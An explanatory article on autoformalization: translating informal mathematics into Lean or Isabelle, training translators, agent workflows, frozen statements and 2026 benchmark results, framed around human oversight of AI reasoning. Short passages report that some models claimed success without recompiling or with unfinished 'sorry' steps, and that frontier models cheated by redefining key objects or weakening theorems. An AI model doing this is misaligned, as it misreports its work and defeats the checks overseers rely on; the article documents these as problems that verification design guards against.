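# Autoformalization: translating informal reasoning into machine-checked proof

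## What is autoformalization, and why might oversight need it?

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of mathematics or other reasoning from ordinary language into a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. The usual targets are Lean and Isabelle, which are proof assistants. People write definitions, statements and proofs in them as code, and the программ rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. Formalizing by hand is slow. Min, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that it took five years for the four colour theorem and eleven for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of equal spheres. Doubt about a proof was sometimes the reason to formalize it. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on computer calculations that reviewers could hardly verify by hand, and a formal version resolved the doubt, as Lee (2026)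 recounts in *(auto)formalization, but why*.

Language models now do much of this translation. They also write their own arguments in prose, faster than experts can read them. Autoformalization therefore interests people who want to keep AI systems under human oversight, which here means being able to tell whether a model's work is right before relying on it. If software could turn a model's argument into code and check the code, people might learn which arguments hold without working through every one.

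### One theorem in Lean

Every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The textbook argument is one sentence: an even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2, so it is not prime. In Lean, the theorem can look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem prime_gt_two_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p := by
  have hne : p ≠ 2 := by omega
  exact hp.odd_of_ne_two hne
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which contains the definitions of "prime" and "odd". Human experts review the library, and *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) puts its size at more than two million lines.

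The line that begins with `theorem` contains the statement. It introduces a natural number `p` and two assumptions, `hp` (`p` is prime) and `h` (2 is less than `p`). The conclusion, that `p` is odd, comes after the last colon. Everything after `:=` is proof. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are small programs that build a proof. The `have` line uses `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to derive from `h` that `p` is not 2. The `exact` line then applies a theorem from Mathlib that every prime other than 2 is odd. Lean accepts this proof even though it doesn't use the textbook's divisor argument.

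Lean's users don't have to trust its tactics, which can be long and have bugs, or the language model that may have written the whole file. Each tactic has to produce a fully spelled-out proof, and the kernel, a small and stable part of Lean, checks every logical step. A faulty tactic or a hallucinating model can therefore waste time, but a bad proof will not pass the check unless the kernel itself has a flaw.

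If one replaces the two proof lines with `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, the file still compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well-formed code, though with a warning. This lets one test whether a statement is well formed before trying to prove it. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, instructs its model to write the statement with `sorry` in the first few actions, compile it, and only then look for a proof. A `sorry` left in a finished proof marks a step that hasn't been proved. When OpenAI published Lean code for ten new results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported the code's "sorry" count of zero as the sign that no step lacked a proof.

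Axioms are the assumptions at the bottom of everything, which Lean accepts without proof. The reference manual of Lean names seven standard ones, and ordinary mathematics uses three of them:

- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once one has merged them into classes.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one.

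Mathlib uses only these three, according to an exchange in the Lean Zulip chat (2025). Another axiom, `sorryAx`, proves anything, and `sorry` works by invoking it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems, so a `sorry` in a supporting lemma shows up. Authors can also add their own axioms, which is why Naskręcki warns that "sorry-free" does not mean "assumption-free".

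Isabelle code reads a little more like a textbook:

```isabelle
theorem prime_gt_two_odd:
  fixes p :: nat
  assumes "prime p" and "2 < p"
  shows "odd p"
```

Lean and Isabelle also differ in their underlying logic. In Lean, a type can depend on a value, so "list of length n" can be a type for each n, while Isabelle's usual logic has simpler types. Isabelle also has its own large collection of proofs, the Archive of Formal Proofs. In both systems, a small kernel checks the proofs that larger, less reliable programs produce. Most recent autoformalization work targets Lean.

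### Translating a statement, translating a proof

Statement autoformalization translates only a theorem's statement. For the example above, the `theorem` line followed by `sorry` would be a complete answer. Proof autoformalization translates a written proof into a formal proof that the checker accepts. According to Naskręcki, the two tasks are hard for different reasons. The hard part of formalizing a proof is search, though each attempt is easy to check. Formalizing a statement is hard because of faithfulness, meaning that the formal version has to make the same claim as its source, and no automatic check can establish that it does.

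The kernel receives a formal statement and a formal proof, and explicit rules determine whether the proof establishes the statement. The English sentence is not part of the input. Suppose, as Naskręcki does, that a translator wrote `p = 4` in the example where it should have written `2 < p`. The new theorem compiles and is easy to prove, because no prime equals 4 and the theorem is therefore vacuously true. The kernel correctly certifies this theorem, but it is not the one the translator was asked to formalize. Compiling a statement without a proof does not show that the translation is correct either. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, treat it only as a precondition for a correct translation.

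According to Min and colleagues, no sound automated method exists for checking a formalization directly against its informal source. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. It defines formalization relative to a criterion E, which determines when an informal and a formal expression mean the same thing. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, nobody can compute E directly, so in practice people use a computable substitute, V. Any automatic test of faithfulness is a choice of V, and it can be wrong wherever V and E differ.

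The kernel still spares people a great deal of checking. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean code for OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. The kernel checks the 20.6 megabytes of proofs, which leaves people 55.6 kilobytes of statements to read, about 1/379 as much. The statements are dense, though, with 218 custom definitions, and reading them takes an expert.

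Researchers use "proof autoformalization" in a looser and a stricter sense, and the difference matters for oversight. In the looser sense, the statement is fixed and any formal proof of it counts. Min and colleagues insist on the stricter sense, in which the formal proof must follow the reasoning of the particular argument it came from. The Lean proof above meets only the looser standard. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that under the looser standard, a formal proof that compiles does not show that the original written proof was correct, since the translating system may have changed the content to get it accepted.

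*AIProver* falls somewhere in between. Its instructions tell the model to follow the written proof "where you can", but they are strict about the theorem statement. If the model weakens the theorem to make it provable, it earns much less than it would for the intended theorem, even if the proof is flawless. This ranking is sensible for checking whether a theorem is true, but judging whether the model reasoned well would also require checking how closely the proof followed its source.

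### More argument than anyone can read

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes that each result took the models about three hours on average, and that the problems counted as solved on the day of release, before other mathematicians had a chance to look. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Without such code, specialists have to check the proofs. OpenAI had acknowledged this in February in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and says that for proofs of this kind "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

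For a while, it seemed that AI systems might write their proofs in checkable form anyway. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level. AlphaProof also solved a problem that only 5 of the 609 contestants had solved.

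A year later, the leading systems wrote their proofs in prose, which human graders had to read. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Another system, Seed-Prover, proved five of the six problems in Lean that year, so formal methods had not fallen far behind. But prose is hard to give up because, as Min and colleagues point out, it needs no special syntax, works in any subject and has vastly more training data.

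The research results of 2026 follow the same order. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a version of its Astra model first found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then worked with the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model formalized each argument in Lean only after that. The Lean code is a translation of reasoning done in ordinary language, so it gives confidence in the manuscript only to the extent that the translation is faithful.

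*Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning with language models, states the hope that an effective translation pipeline would let people check whether a model's prose derivation is correct.

Some people doubt that this is the right remedy. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue, as they did in a well-known 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, that a theorem becomes credible when people read, criticize and use it. They think human attention is scarce, and that a flood of machine proofs uses it up whether or not a kernel has approved them. Friedman takes a milder view. He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority and no substitute for convincing himself. This seems right as an account of how mathematicians come to understand things, but oversight doesn't always require that understanding. A supervisor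 with 722 manuscripts would gain a lot from knowing which ones contain a false step, even if nobody had yet understood the rest. Whether translation can provide that knowledge depends largely on how faithful it is.

### Szegedy's proposal

The idea that translating informal reasoning into formal proof and checking it could supply a reliable signal about that reasoning owes much to Christian Szegedy's *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Szegedy, then at Google, wanted to use the signal to train machines to reason. Nearly all mathematics exists only in prose, so a system that learned from formal libraries alone would soon run short of material. A system that explored formal mathematics unguided could not tell interesting theorems from pointless ones.

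In a draft written a year before publication, Szegedy (2019) begins with a simple loop. A translator reads an informal theorem and produces several formal candidates, and a prover tries to prove or refute each one. The translator then trains on the candidates that turn out to be true but not trivial. Textbook theorems are usually true, and the loop relies on the plausible guess that mistranslating one usually makes it false or trivial, so a candidate with a non-trivial proof is probably a good translation. Better translation then gives the prover more theorems to train on, and a better prover can fill larger gaps in informal arguments.

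Szegedy thought direct translation was too brittle and proposed an indirect method. One neural network, e, maps each formal statement s to a list of numbers e(s), so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. A second network, a, takes an image of the informal text x and outputs a(x), a prediction of the list for its correct formalization. A third guides a search toward a(x), deriving new theorems from those already proved. When the search proves a non-trivial statement s with e(s) close to a(x), the pair of x and s becomes new training data.

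The draft acknowledges that this could fail and describes the notion of "not trivially correct" as a bit fuzzy. If the filter is too weak, wrong translations enter the training data, the translator learns from them, and its translations get steadily worse.

Failed proofs are harder to interpret in oversight than in the training loop, where the theorems come from textbooks and can be presumed true. A model's new argument may be wrong, so when the system finds no proof, the fault may lie in the argument, the translation or the prover. A system that keeps trying translations until it can prove one will also tend to favour statements that are easy to prove. Szegedy has since made the case for safety explicitly in an interview, TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). He contrasts the informal reasoning of language models, which is open to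 error and subversion, with reasoning that formal systems can prove correct.

### From McCarthy to the first language models

The goal is much older than the term. John McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computers should check mathematical proofs, and doctoral theses by Donald Simon in 1990 and Claus Zinn in 2004 tackled proofs in natural language but produced nothing usable. From 2014, Cezary Kaliszyk, Josef Urban and Jiří Vyskočil trained parsers on matched pairs of informal and formal text. Mensfelt and colleagues date the word "autoformalization" to 2018, when Qingxiang Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban began to apply neural networks to the task. In *Exploration of neural machine translation in autoformalization of mathematics in Mizar*, Wang, Brown and colleagues (2020) tried using three neural models built for translating between human languages to translate sentences into the language of Mizar,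 an older proof assistant.

In 2022, researchers began using general language models for autoformalization, a more direct route than Szegedy had expected. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex a few worked examples and asked it to translate competition problems into Isabelle. Codex translated 38 of 150 perfectly (25.3%), and the researchers had to inspect all 150 by hand to find them. The rate varied from 17 of 50 in number theory to 8 of 50 in intermediate algebra, and the most frequent fault was a mismatch between an informal notion and its formal definition. The result still surprised the researchers, because Isabelle proofs made up less than 0.2% of the model's training data. Training a theorem prover on Codex's translations also raised its success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, from 29.6% to 35.2%. These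 figures describe a model that is now several generations old.

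## How does a system translate a statement or a proof?

The Codex experiments of 2022 used the simplest method, prompting with examples. The model receives a few theorems with their formal versions, then writes a formal version of a new theorem. This requires no further training, and the examples show which formal language and style to use. But a few examples can't cover the contents of a large library or correct the model when it misreads a problem.

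Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *StepFun-Formalizer*, illustrate both weaknesses with a contest problem. Victoria wants at least 550 donuts, which come only in dozens at $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to prove that the least Victoria can pay is $344.54. Claude 4, a general-purpose model, understood the problem but used a Lean function, `Nat.ceil_div`, that does not exist. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a model that specializes in translating into Lean, made a different kind of mistake:

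```lean
theorem a : IsLeast {x | ∃ n : ℕ, x = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 ∣ n ∧ n ≥ 550} 344.54 := by sorry
```

The set contains the possible costs `x`. Since `n` has to be at least 550 and divisible by 12, it must count donuts, yet the formula charges $7.49 for each one. The statement also never says that `x` is a real number, so Lean rejects it with a type error. StepFun-Formalizer, the model that Wu and colleagues trained, got both points right:

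```lean
theorem c : IsLeast {x : ℝ | ∃ n : ℕ, x = n * 7.49 ∧ 12 * n ≥ 550} 344.54 := by sorry
```

Here `n` counts dozens. Victoria needs 46 of them, and 46 × 7.49 is 344.54.

### Where the training pairs come from

A specialized translator learns from pairs of informal and formal text, but people have written few of these. One way to get more is back-translation, which turns existing Lean code into English. *Herald* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with Mathlib. Human experts have already reviewed Mathlib's code, so any new mistake is in the English, and a model trained on the pairs still has good Lean as its target.

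A Lean theorem refers to other definitions by name, and when the language model had no English version of those definitions, it tended to make up meanings for them. Gao and colleagues therefore sorted Mathlib into levels. They started with statements that depend on no others and worked upward, so the model could always use the earlier translations. Five doctoral students who knew Lean read samples over six rounds and added rules to the prompt to address the faults they found.

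They got more pairs by cutting proofs into pieces. At every point in a Lean proof, the available facts and the remaining goal form a separate small theorem. They also had a model rephrase the English, for instance by leaving out conditions that a textbook would take for granted, because back-translated English is stiffer and more explicit than what mathematicians write. The final dataset has 580,000 statement pairs and 44,000 proof pairs.

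The translator they trained on it had 128 attempts at each theorem and succeeded if at least one attempt both compiled and passed an automatic comparison of meaning. The paper's abstract and body give slightly different scores, but in both the model translated well over 90% of the miniF2F competition problems and less than a quarter of the theorems from more advanced textbooks. These 2024 figures are only of historical interest, but the gap between competition problems and advanced mathematics also appears in later systems.

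Other developers start from informal problems, which are plentiful, and have a model translate them into Lean. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers of Kimina-Autoformalizer began with human-annotated pairs and then used expert iteration, in which the model trains on those of its own translations that pass a filter. Szegedy's loop works the same way but uses a theorem prover as the filter, while Kimina-Autoformalizer's developers used an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade whether a translation is faithful.

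StepFun-Formalizer learned in turn from Kimina-Autoformalizer's translations. Wu and colleagues had Kimina-Autoformalizer translate about 256,000 problems sixteen times each and discarded the translations that did not compile. They sorted the remaining translations of each problem into groups that Lean could prove equivalent, and kept one from the largest group. Another language model removed statements that were too simple or contradicted themselves, which left 183,000 pairs of problems and translations. This kind of majority vote among translations raised Kimina-Autoformalizer's own score on one benchmark from 35.1% to 45.9%, but it does not correct a misreading that most of the sixteen attempts share.

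These pairs taught the new model Lean's vocabulary. To teach it to understand problems, Wu and colleagues took problems that people had already formalized and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out the reasoning that leads from the English to the Lean. The reasoning restates the problem, lists its mathematical objects and finds the Lean counterpart of each. The researchers trained the model on about 5,800 such examples.

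Reinforcement learning came last. In this method, a model produces many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model earned a reward when Lean could prove its statement equivalent to a human-written one. This test is a much better signal than whether the statement compiles, but it requires a correct human translation of every training problem. It also misses some good answers, because the automatic search for a proof of equivalence is deliberately narrow.

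### Library search and error messages

A search tool can fix invented functions like `Nat.ceil_div`. It takes a description of a concept and returns definitions and theorems that exist in the library. One search may not be enough for a statement that involves several unfamiliar concepts. *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) breaks a statement into concepts, breaks those down further, and arranges them all in a graph. It then builds the formal statement up from the concepts it has matched to the library. It can also write new definitions for concepts the library lacks.

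Lean itself provides another source of help. A system can run Lean on each candidate, return the error message to the model and ask for a new version. Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026), in *LeanFlow*, a system for translating whole papers, give a small example:

```lean
theorem add_comm_candidate (x y : ℕ) : x + y = y + x := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` proves an equation when both sides compute to the same expression. It fails here because Lean can't compute either sum without values for `x` and `y`. The model receives the error and the goal that was open at that point, `x + y = y + x`, which is a strong hint to look for the theorem that addition is commutative. Models need many such retries, so checks must be fast. Milikić and colleagues store everything Lean has computed before the current theorem, which cuts the time for a check from a few seconds to tens of milliseconds.

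Error messages help with syntax, types and missing names, but they would not reveal the misread price in the donut example. Lean would have reported a type error for `x`, and a model could have repaired it. The repaired statement would then compile but be false, because at $7.49 per donut the least possible cost is $4,134.48.

### Adding a judge of meaning

In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an LLM judge, or critic, to catch mistakes of this kind. The critic receives the English problem and the Lean statement and decides whether they agree. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 4,000 translations with expert labels, half of them correct and half incorrect. The reward was 1 when the critic's verdict matched the label and had the right format, and 0 otherwise.

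This setup trains only the judge. The translator is an unmodified Kimina-Autoformalizer, which the system reruns until both Lean and the judge accept the result. Peng and colleagues tested this on 50 problems and had people check the output. A single attempt was correct 38% of the time. Retrying until the statement compiled raised this to 54%, and retrying until the judge also approved raised it to 84%.

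Retrying until a fallible judge accepts a translation can also select for the judge's mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad translations, the most accurate of the trained judges still accepted 14.4% of the bad ones. If a translator keeps getting a problem wrong, each retry is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong version. This seems to have happened less often than that error rate might suggest. In a sample of 500 problems, 12.6% had an accepted translation after one attempt and 52.8% after 200. The judge makes the accepted translations more reliable, but nearly half of these problems never got one.

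### From a written proof to a formal one

Proofs bring a difficulty of their own. A written proof skips whatever its readers can supply, and the kernel needs every step. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method for Isabelle that Albert Jiang, Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits the work between two kinds of program. In the summary of Gao and colleagues, a language model turns a written proof into a formal outline, and automated provers fill in the gaps. For the theorem that primes greater than 2 are odd, the outline might look like this:

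```isabelle
theorem prime_gt_two_odd:
  fixes p :: nat
  assumes "prime p" and "2 < p"
  shows "odd p"
proof
  assume "even p"
  then obtain k where "p = 2 * k" and "1 < k" sorry
  then have "¬ prime p" sorry
  then show False sorry
qed
```

The outline follows the textbook argument by contradiction. If `p` were even, it would be twice some `k` greater than 1, so it would not be prime. Each `sorry` marks a gap, which Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to automated provers, then tries to fill separately. Each gap is far easier to prove than the whole theorem. Language models are good at producing the overall plan of a proof but, in 2022, were bad at getting every detail right. The automated provers had the opposite strengths.

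A gap may stay open because a step is false, because a true step is too large for the provers, or because the step was translated badly. The method doesn't distinguish between these causes. It also keeps only the main steps of the written proof, since the provers may close a gap by any route they find. Cabral, Do and colleagues (2026), in *ProofFlow*, argue that proof translators still often lose the meaning and logical structure of the original argument in order to produce code that runs. Their system represents a proof as a graph of dependent steps, and keeping that structure is a main goal of the design.

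### An agent project, step by step

By 2026, most large projects used agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads and edits files, runs Lean, looks at the result and decides what to do next. It searches the library, repairs errors and sketches proofs as part of the same process.

Scott Armstrong, a mathematician who works on differential equations, describes how he runs such projects in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026). His example is the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which concerns how irregular solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can be. As of October 2026, the process went as follows.

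1. Armstrong puts the sources into a folder, preferably several papers or books with different proofs of the theorem. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks for the proof that will be most convenient to formalize, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus audits its findings.
2. A cheaper Claude model, Sonnet, writes a detailed outline of the chosen proof, which Armstrong calls the blueprint. Anyone who already has a suitable paper can skip these first two steps.
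3. An orchestrating agent manages the construction of a dependency graph. The nodes are statements, and the arrows show which ones imply which.
4. Agents write the most important statements in Lean, including the key lemmas as well as the main theorems. They then freeze them, so that no agent can change them later.
5. The orchestrator gives the lemmas to as many as twelve agents at once. Most of them run GPT-6 Luna, which is very cheap and gets about 80% of the work right. Stronger models clean up the rest and take over the most difficult parts.
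6. Sonnet agents carry out the audits.

A model that fails a fifth of the time can be trusted with most of a proof because the kernel catches faulty proofs. The kernel can't catch an incorrectly formalized statement, so it makes sense to use the more expensive models for planning and auditing.

People used to do the planning. Blueprints come from large collaborations among mathematicians, and Zhu, Monticone and colleagues describe them in *LeanArchitect* as dependency graphs that link informal mathematics to formal declarations. Min and colleagues object that projects based on blueprints don't scale, because experts must break each proof into tiny lemmas written more like code than like a textbook. In April 2026, Armstrong and Kempe reported in *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean* that they still supplied detailed blueprints themselves and stepped in whenever the work stalled,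 but six months later Armstrong was leaving the blueprint to a model.

The graph also makes up for the agents' poor memory. Several of Anthropic's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer of 2026 failed. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents made some early progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. Agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next. Each statement also had a plain-language description, so that agents could find and reuse results that other agents had already proved.

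A plan can still be wrong, and the agents revised theirs as they went. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a case in which one agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the proof relied on a deep theorem of Kenneth Ribet, which the project had estimated would take months.

Armstrong also gives his agents skill files, written instructions on how to organize a Lean project. Cameron Freer shared one for Claude in October 2025. In *Lean Skill for Claude Code*, Freer says that it reduced Claude's tendency to claim success without recompiling, or with axioms and `sorry`s still in the code.

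It's unclear how much of this apparatus will last. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, write that they needed special workflows and skills when they began in early 2026, but that by November these were "largely unnecessary". They offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, used even less on a project in financial mathematics. Traytel more or less asked Claude to formalize a particular paper in Isabelle, then gave it a lot of encouragement and occasionally suggested looking in the Archive of Formal Proofs before formalizing a new concept. Some structure still emerged, as Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit and Claude Opus 5 then continued from Fable's notes and plans.

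### Why freeze the statements?

LeanFlow's design shows most clearly why the statements should be settled before proving begins. The system first records which passage of the paper each planned definition or theorem comes from. It then writes all the statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and makes sure they compile. Next, a language model that has not seen the earlier conversation compares the statements with the paper. It looks for changes that are easy to miss, such as an added assumption, a weaker conclusion, a variable that ranges over the wrong kind of number, or "for every" and "there exists" in the wrong order. If it finds one, the system redrafts the statement. Proving starts only after the statements are approved, and the agent may then add helper lemmas but may not change the approved statements.

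Without this rule, an agent that can't prove a theorem could add an assumption or weaken the conclusion until the proof goes through. Lean would accept the result, but the earlier review would no longer apply, because the reviewer approved a different statement. The rule also protects other agents' work in a large project. They may already be using a lemma before anyone has proved it, and changing its wording can break their proofs.

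Milikić and colleagues show what the review adds with a paper on Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². The paper proves that a single triple of polynomials can generate all of them. These polynomials have fractions as coefficients but give whole numbers for whole-number inputs. Without the review, the model represented them only as functions from whole numbers to fractions. The draft compiled, but the paper's result is interesting because it is about polynomials, since it is trivial that some function lists all the triples. The reviewed version defined actual polynomials and proved separately that their values are whole numbers.

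Milikić and colleagues acknowledge that freezing may leave the agent stuck with a theorem that nobody can prove if the paper contains a typo or leaves out a condition, or if the review misses a translation error. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and Anthropic reports that this caught several false ones early. The pipeline that Blanchet (2026) describes in *PaperFormalizer* asks the author whenever a statement allows more than one reading. Because a model did the reviewing in LeanFlow, Milikić and colleagues also had experts confirm that the final statements were faithful.

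They also tested how much controlling the proving process matters. LeanFlow normally gives the agent one theorem at a time and keeps a record of failed attempts. With this queue and the full set of tools, Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, finished both of the papers they tried, in 1,043 and 1,278 model calls. Without the queue, it reached its limit of 2,000 calls on both papers and finished neither. GPT-5.5 finished both papers under every condition, and the workflow mainly reduced the amount of text it had to read. They ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern agrees with Liehr and colleagues' finding that stronger models depend less on outside control to finish their proofs. The case for freezing statements doesn't weaken in the same way, because a stronger model can still prove the wrong theorem.

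### When the definitions are missing

Translating the sentence about odd primes is easy partly because Mathlib already defines "prime" and "odd". Many areas of mathematics don't yet have the formal definitions they need. Min and colleagues use the term theory-level autoformalization for translating a whole subject, with its axioms, definitions, lemmas and proofs, into one coherent library.

Min and colleagues picture such a library as a tower, using Euclidean geometry as their example. The bottom layer contains primitive notions, such as points and what it means for two points to lie on the same side of a line, along with the axioms that govern them. The next layer defines angles and triangles. Notation, basic lemmas and tactics come above that, and the Pythagorean theorem can be stated and proved only at the top. The best method they cite scored 71.4% on statements in the top layer, and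 it relied on layers below that people had built. They add that no method attempted those lower layers when they wrote, but the agents in the Fermat project have since defined many of the concepts they needed.

Armstrong and Kempe give a good picture of what the lower layers involve. The theory they formalized shows that solutions of certain differential equations are continuous even when the coefficients of the equation are very irregular. It has been in textbooks for decades. But the solutions may have no derivative in the usual sense, so the theory works with weak derivatives. A function g is a weak derivative of f in the i-th direction if

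∫ f ∂ᵢφ dx = −∫ g φ dx

for every smooth function φ that is zero outside a closed, bounded part of the region. Lean had no library for functions with weak derivatives on bounded regions. The one that Armstrong and Kempe built with the help of language models runs to about 20,000 lines, all of it needed before the main argument could begin.

Much of the difficulty lay in choosing definitions that later proofs could use. Mathematicians can simply write on paper that a function has a weak derivative, but in Lean, a theorem stating only that one exists is awkward to use when many later steps must refer to the same derivative. The library therefore bundles each function with a particular derivative and bounds on its size. Another difficulty was that Mathlib treats two functions in these spaces as the same if they differ only on a negligible set, and converting between the resulting classes and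 ordinary functions could exceed Lean's limits on computation. Armstrong and Kempe therefore worked with ordinary functions wherever possible.

None of these decisions appears in the textbook, so a system that translates sentence by sentence has no text to translate them from. In *AutoformBench*, a set of 341 formalization tasks from advanced sources, Cabannes (2026) finds that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model can build the missing definitions and lemmas. Bastounis and colleagues treat translating a whole text as a separate problem, much harder than finding a formal proof of a given theorem, because every definition and dependency has to keep its meaning.

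Definitions are also harder to check than theorems, because a definition has no proof that could fail. When a mistranslated theorem is false, attempts to prove it fail and somebody may notice. With a slightly wrong definition, agents can prove thousands of theorems about the wrong notion, and the kernel will accept them all. Proving the standard facts about a new notion gives some protection, since a badly wrong definition would make some of those facts false.

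## What can current systems formalize, and at what cost?

By late 2026, AI systems had proved every problem in the main Lean collection of university competition problems. They could also prove most theorems from graduate textbooks once people had written the formal statements, and a team of agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Systems were less reliable at writing formal statements, which most well-known scores don't measure.

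### Competition and coursework problems

For several years, researchers measured progress mainly on three sets of problems. miniF2F contains formal statements of high-school competition problems. PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam Competition, a hard exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In both, a system receives a statement in Lean and has to prove it. ProofNet covers undergraduate coursework and, as *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) notes, pairs each informal statement with a formal one, so researchers can also use it to test translation.

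Scores on miniF2F rose from about 35% in 2022 to nearly 100% in 2025, when Seed-Prover's developers declared the benchmark saturated. PutnamBench took a little longer to solve. In July 2024, one of its creators reported in the Lean Zulip chat that the methods they had tried had solved a total of one of the 640 Lean problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved 637 of 672 by December 2025, and it solved them all in August 2026. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five systems with perfect scores by the end of September, under slightly different rules about the answer when a problem asks for one.

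Logical Intelligence reports that a perfect score took an average of about $74 and six hours per problem, and that the most expensive problem cost $1,469. Old Putnam problems have published solutions, which may have been in a model's training data. The December 2025 exam was a cleaner test because its problems were new. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company's prover solved all twelve in Lean, eight of them within the exam time.

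The latest figure for ProofNet is less informative, because the agents that finished PutnamBench would probably do much better. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a best score of 47.3% in June 2026, for the model LongCat-Flash-Prover with 32 attempts per problem.

### AutoformBench

Most problems in these three sets are short and self-contained, and Mathlib already defines the concepts they need. Cabannes and colleagues at Meta therefore built AutoformBench (published November 26, 2026) from harder material. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT lecture notes, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. The theorems go beyond Mathlib but are close enough to it that a system can build on what is already there.

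Experts with at least PhD-level training wrote each theorem in Lean, along with any definitions it needed. A second expert then reviewed the result, as did the researchers with help from AI models. This took more than copying. One source states that the minimum of a certain function F can be computed as

min F(A) = F(V) − min ‖s‖₁,

but both terms on the right should have a factor of ½. The Lean version includes the missing factors. A literal translation would have been false, and no model could have proved it.

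The tested model receives the frozen statement and the textbook's proof. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, but it has no internet access and can spend at most $200 per task. It may add any definitions and lemmas. A grading program then copies only the model's proof files into a clean version of the task and checks that the theorem is unchanged and uses only permitted axioms. An independently written kernel checks the proof again. Cabannes and colleagues consider these checks necessary because many frontier models tend to cheat, for example by using Lean's flexible syntax to redefine a key object.

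They tested nine models, all released between May and September 2026. The last column compares costs on the 129 tasks that every model solved.

| Model | Release | Tasks solved (of 341) | Median cost relative to the cheapest model on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 281 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 211 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 201 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 181 | 8.6 |
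| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 180 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | 179 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 165 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 152 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 150 | 9.7 |

Largely the same tasks are hard for all the models. All nine failed on 59 tasks. Astra solved 66, and the other eight together solved only one that Astra missed. DeepSeek's model is far weaker than Astra, but it costs so little that it was the cheapest choice on 85 of the 129 shared tasks.

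The 3,069 runs cost $125,606 in total, or about $41 each, and failed runs accounted for 62% of that. Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs exhausted the $200 budget. In the others, the model gave up. The researchers normally told a model to continue if it gave up before spending a tenth of its budget. This rule led Gemini 3.7 Flash to solve 41 tasks it had first abandoned and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to solve 39, but it didn't help three Claude models.

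Being able to run Lean matters much more than persistence. Answering in a single reply without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of the 230 tasks with only one theorem to prove (2.6%). With tools, it solved 163 (70.9%). Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 3 without tools and 148 with them. The researchers also removed tools one at a time on a sample of 72 tasks. Sol solved 43 or 44 with every tool available and 44 without the dedicated Mathlib search tool, but only 4 when it couldn't run Lean. Current models seem to know the mathematics well enough, but they can rarely write a long formal proof unless they can run Lean to see where it fails.

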